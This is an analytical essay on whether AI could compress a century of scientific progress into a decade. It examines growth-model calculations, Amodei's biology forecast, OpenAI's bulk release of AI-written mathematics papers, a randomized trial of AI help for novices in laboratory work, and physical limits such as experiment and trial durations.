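For progress to be ten times as fast, research effort first has to rise 21.5-fold, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Effort then has to grow as much in ten years as it normally would in a hundred to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as ten years of 40% growth, which is 29-fold, for a total of about 620-fold. But a hundred years of 4% growth is 50-fold, so the total should be nearer 1,100-fold. If effort rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to reach about 2,700 times its initial level. These corrections do little to weaken their conclusion, since even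 fivefold growth a year multiplies effort about ten-millionfold in a decade.

They calculate that fivefold growth would bring more than 300 years of progress. Solving the equation with smooth growth gives about 280 years. The table shows this and other cases, in years of progress at the normal rate. In the last two columns, the amount of laboratory work and equipment stays fixed and accounts for 30% of research costs.

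| Yearly growth in AI research effort | Only thinking matters | Experiments fixed, elasticity 1 | Experiments fixed, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 80 | 47 | 16 |
| 5-fold | 280 | 170 | 18 |
| 25-fold | 660 | 430 | 18 |

The middle column uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's own allowance for physical work. They take the 30% cost share from American data on research spending and assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5 it can't, and the world would make at most 18 years of progress in the decade, however many AI researchers there were. If the world also increased its experiments tenfold over the decade, the limit would rise to about 36 years. The elasticity therefore matters far more than the growth rate of AI, and it can't be inferred from the 30% cost share alone.

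MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace some laboratory work with simulation, and they expect high returns to draw money into laboratories. These are good reasons to think that the elasticity isn't close to 0, but they don't show that it is as high as 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. That may be true, but a century of progress that included no new medicine would be much less than the phrase suggests.

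In a footnote, they try a more pessimistic model, in which each tenfold rise in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. In this model, a ten-millionfold rise makes progress about 13 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. After accounting for that, they accept that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

### Amodei's estimate for biology

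Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has worked as a biologist, reached a similar figure for biology and medicine, where experiments matter a great deal. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in these fields within 5 to 10 years. He called his predictions guesses, and they don't come from a growth model.

He observes that a few discoveries, mostly new tools for measuring or altering living things, account for more than half of biology's progress. He counts about one such discovery a year and thinks that many more talented researchers could raise the rate at least tenfold. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If all they lacked was insight, a cleverer researcher could have saved most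 of those years.

CRISPR is a persuasive example of a missed opportunity, but people can only name the ones that someone eventually noticed, so it is hard to know how many remain. Drug research also gives reason for caution, because its productivity fell as effort rose. Amodei could answer that the extra effort came from ordinary researchers, while he is talking about exceptional ones.

He expects three things to limit the gain. Experiments take time, the available data are often too noisy to isolate a single effect, and regulation adds delays to clinical trials that he thinks are needless. He therefore rejects the idea that AI would transform the world within days. But he disagrees with biologists who see AI only as a tool for analysing data, since he imagines systems that choose the experiments and direct people or robots to carry them out.

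### Mathematics

Mathematics should be among the easiest fields to accelerate because a proof needs no laboratory. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an AI model it had not made public. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If each group settled one problem, the model settled about 9% of them, but some results are only partial and OpenAI may have left out lesser successes.

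About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence about the true error rate because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

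Even after Lean has verified a proof, a person has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and work out why the result is true. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. If an expert needed two weeks for each manuscript, checking all 722 would take one person about 28 years. Finding the proofs took far less time, so understanding them may now be the slow step in this part of mathematics.

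The time an AI model takes to produce a single result can also be misleading. In September OpenAI claimed that its model had taken about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the allegation is true, the 88-hour figure excludes an unknown amount of human work.

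The October release shows that AI can now produce new mathematics in bulk. It doesn't show how much faster mathematics is advancing, because nobody yet knows how many of the results are correct, or how many will help to prove others. It also can't show how fast AI is improving at mathematics, since OpenAI chose both the problems and what to publish. Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because they are so specific. That would be a step towards setting its own research agenda, although it is harder to identify important problems than solvable ones.

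A fixed list of problems gives a better measure. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Epoch AI has built a test from open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each system gets an offline library of papers and some mathematical software, and has to answer in Lean. If successive systems attempt the same problems with the same amount of computation, the number they solve shows whether they are getting better at mathematics.

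This test has weaknesses too. Some problems are harder in Lean, because a deep theorem that a written paper can cite may have to be proved from scratch in Lean. Published solutions will also enter the training data of later systems, which could then repeat an answer without solving the problem.

### Laboratory biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on whether AI helps people do laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading language models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Neither group received instructions for the procedures.

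Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect in either direction. In cell culture, the task that most people completed, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

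The participants' records suggest why the gain was modest. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in the cloning task they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show the physical technique.

The trial is only indirect evidence about the pace of science. It measured whether beginners could carry out known procedures, whereas Amodei's forecast is about AI that designs new experiments for skilled people or robots to perform. The models it used are also more than a year old. But the trial shows that high scores on written biology tests don't necessarily bring similar gains in a laboratory, which is a reason to distrust forecasts based on such tests alone.

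### Where AI tools lead researchers

AI could also affect progress by changing what scientists choose to study. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and found about 311,000, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

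To compare the range of topics, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how widely equal-sized samples of papers spread. The AI papers covered a 4.6% narrower range than the others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular result without building on each other's work.

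The narrowing is small. The 4.6% figure compares AI papers, a tiny minority, with other papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole now covers 4.6% less ground. Hao and colleagues also say that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Their most useful finding about pace is that AI research is concentrated where data are plentiful. New fields, which renew the supply of easy discoveries, usually start with little data. If AI draws researchers away from them, it could speed up work on known problems but delay work on new ones. However, most of the evidence predates today's language models, and a system that could run its own experiments might not be limited to fields that already have data.

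### What takes a minimum amount of time

Some steps in research can't be hurried by thinking harder. Amodei notes that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and studies of people often take years. How much these delays matter depends on how many of the slow steps have to happen one after another.

Suppose that developing and testing a treatment takes ten years, and that each new treatment builds on the last. A century then has room for ten rounds. Ten rounds would fit into a decade only if each took a year, which is about what Amodei thinks possible for a drug that works well. They would fit into a year only if each took about five weeks, which is less time than many animal experiments need.

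Running experiments in parallel can reduce the number of rounds needed, though each round still takes just as long. A laboratory that tests a thousand variants at once may learn in one round what would otherwise have taken several. This is why Amodei can be open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years yet very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one. A vast number of projects could advance together once the first results arrive, but those results have to wait for the first experiments to finish.

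The length of a clinical trial is partly a choice. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that a key American approval meeting took place almost a month after the trial results came out, and that the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Better drugs would also need smaller trials, since large effects are easier to detect. A treatment for ageing is harder to test quickly because its main effects take decades to appear. Researchers could rely on an early sign, such as a change in the blood, but only if long-term records already show that the sign predicts how long people stay healthy.

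Simulation has a similar limit, because scientists must first do slow work to train and check it. It can then replace many experiments, but in a field without that work, the first experiments still take as long as before. The AI system AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match what it did in one year. But AlphaFold was trained on structures that laboratories had already worked out, and its predictions don't fully explain how a protein behaves.

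Building instruments takes time as well. New power stations and advanced factories usually take one to three years, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months, so money and priority can shorten the work. A research instrument such as a particle accelerator is often the first of its kind, and its designers may need to build and test one version before they know how to improve the next. Robots could speed up construction, and simulation could catch some mistakes in advance. Experiments on living things are harder to speed up. Fruit flies are convenient because a population can double its total mass in less than a week, but a treatment that works in flies still has to go through trials in people.
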